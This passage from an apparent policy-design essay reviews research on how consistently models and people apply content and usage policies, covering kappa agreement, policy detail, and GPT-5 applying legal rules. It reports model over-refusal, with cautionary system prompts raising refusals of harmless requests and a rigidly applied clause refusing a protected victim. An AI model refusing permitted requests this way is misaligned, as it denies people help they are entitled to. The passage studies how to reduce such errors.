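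Telling a model to be more careful may make it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that standing instructions change how readily a model refuses more than how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Better use of evidence can reduce both wrongful refusals and failures to refuse. Yang and colleagues trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has learned during the task. Across ten set-ups, it raised completion of permitted tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and blocking of disguised forbidden tasks by 5.4. A clause that depends on something the agent can look up, such as a company's written permission, gives it more evidence to use than one that depends on "serious harm".

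### How consistently people and models apply a policy

If two reviewers read "clear signs" differently, users can't predict how a provider will treat them. People who know a detailed policy well can agree closely. Two members of Majumdar and colleagues' team independently judged 4,000 Bluesky posts, and their agreement scored 0.813 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They had worked on the same project, so an ordinary team of moderators might agree less.

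The researchers then gave several models versions of the policy with different amounts of detail. When the policy included each category's scope and exceptions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and a combined measure of misses and false alarms improved by up to 25%. This supports spelling out exceptions, as the combined draft does.

The best model, Gemini 3.5, found about 18 of the 27 unsafe random posts (67%) and wrongly flagged 15 of the 973 safe ones (1.5%), so 55% of its flags were correct. The miss rate is a rough estimate because there were so few unsafe posts.

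Each model kept 95–96% of its decisions when the amount of detail changed. *Case as Judge* (2026), however, warns that minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions on the same content. The two are compatible, since a 4% change would affect 40,000 decisions in a million without any change in what users did.

Agreement falls when the cases are hard. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Three leading models of the time judged whether answers to these requests complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Any two of them agreed in only about 70% of cases, and the three together scored 0.42 on a version of kappa for several judges. Much of the disagreement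 came from different readings of the same principles.

People and models can disagree about as often. In the study of system prompts, a person and an automated judge each sorted 105 model responses by how the model had handled the request, and they chose the same category for 72. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also found that five older models often disagreed with each other when labelling answers about drugs and weapons.

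Kappa can be low even when a rule is clear. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people judged whether 60 model responses followed the developers' written rules. Their kappa scores were low mainly because nearly all the responses complied, so the raters would have agreed often by chance. A provider testing the combined draft should therefore also report the percentage of cases on which raters agree, and include plenty of borderline requests in the test.

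Rewriting helps when the wording itself is ambiguous. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method that finds and revises rules that a panel of AI models interprets differently. It also gives the models instructions for reading rules, similar to the conventions courts use for statutes. Both steps made judgements significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of chatbot conversations. For the combined draft, the provider could list what counts as a clear sign: the person has blocked the user, moved without leaving an address, or obtained a court order.

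Models can also apply a vague standard very consistently when the surrounding materials make its meaning clear. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment in which 61 American federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Some judges had a rule that selected the state where the accident happened, while others had a standard that selected the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The judges reached the legally expected answer 52% of the time and did somewhat better under the rule, though that difference could have been due to chance. GPT-5 reached the expected answer in all 200 runs, whether it had the rule or the standard.

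The precedents in the experiment were chosen so that the standard pointed to one answer, the state where both parties lived. A new usage policy has no such precedents, so GPT-5's score doesn't show that it would apply "serious harm" consistently. Published decisions on real cases could gradually supply such precedents.

Some of the judges' departures from the law may have been deliberate. One state capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the victim's losses came to $750,000. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have been trying to do justice to a badly injured woman.

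A human reviewer might likewise allow the request from the woman with the protection order, even though the combined draft forbids it. A model that applies the clause as formally as GPT-5 applied the law would always refuse her and anyone else in her position. The provider could find that error with a single test request and correct it for all of them by adding one exception.
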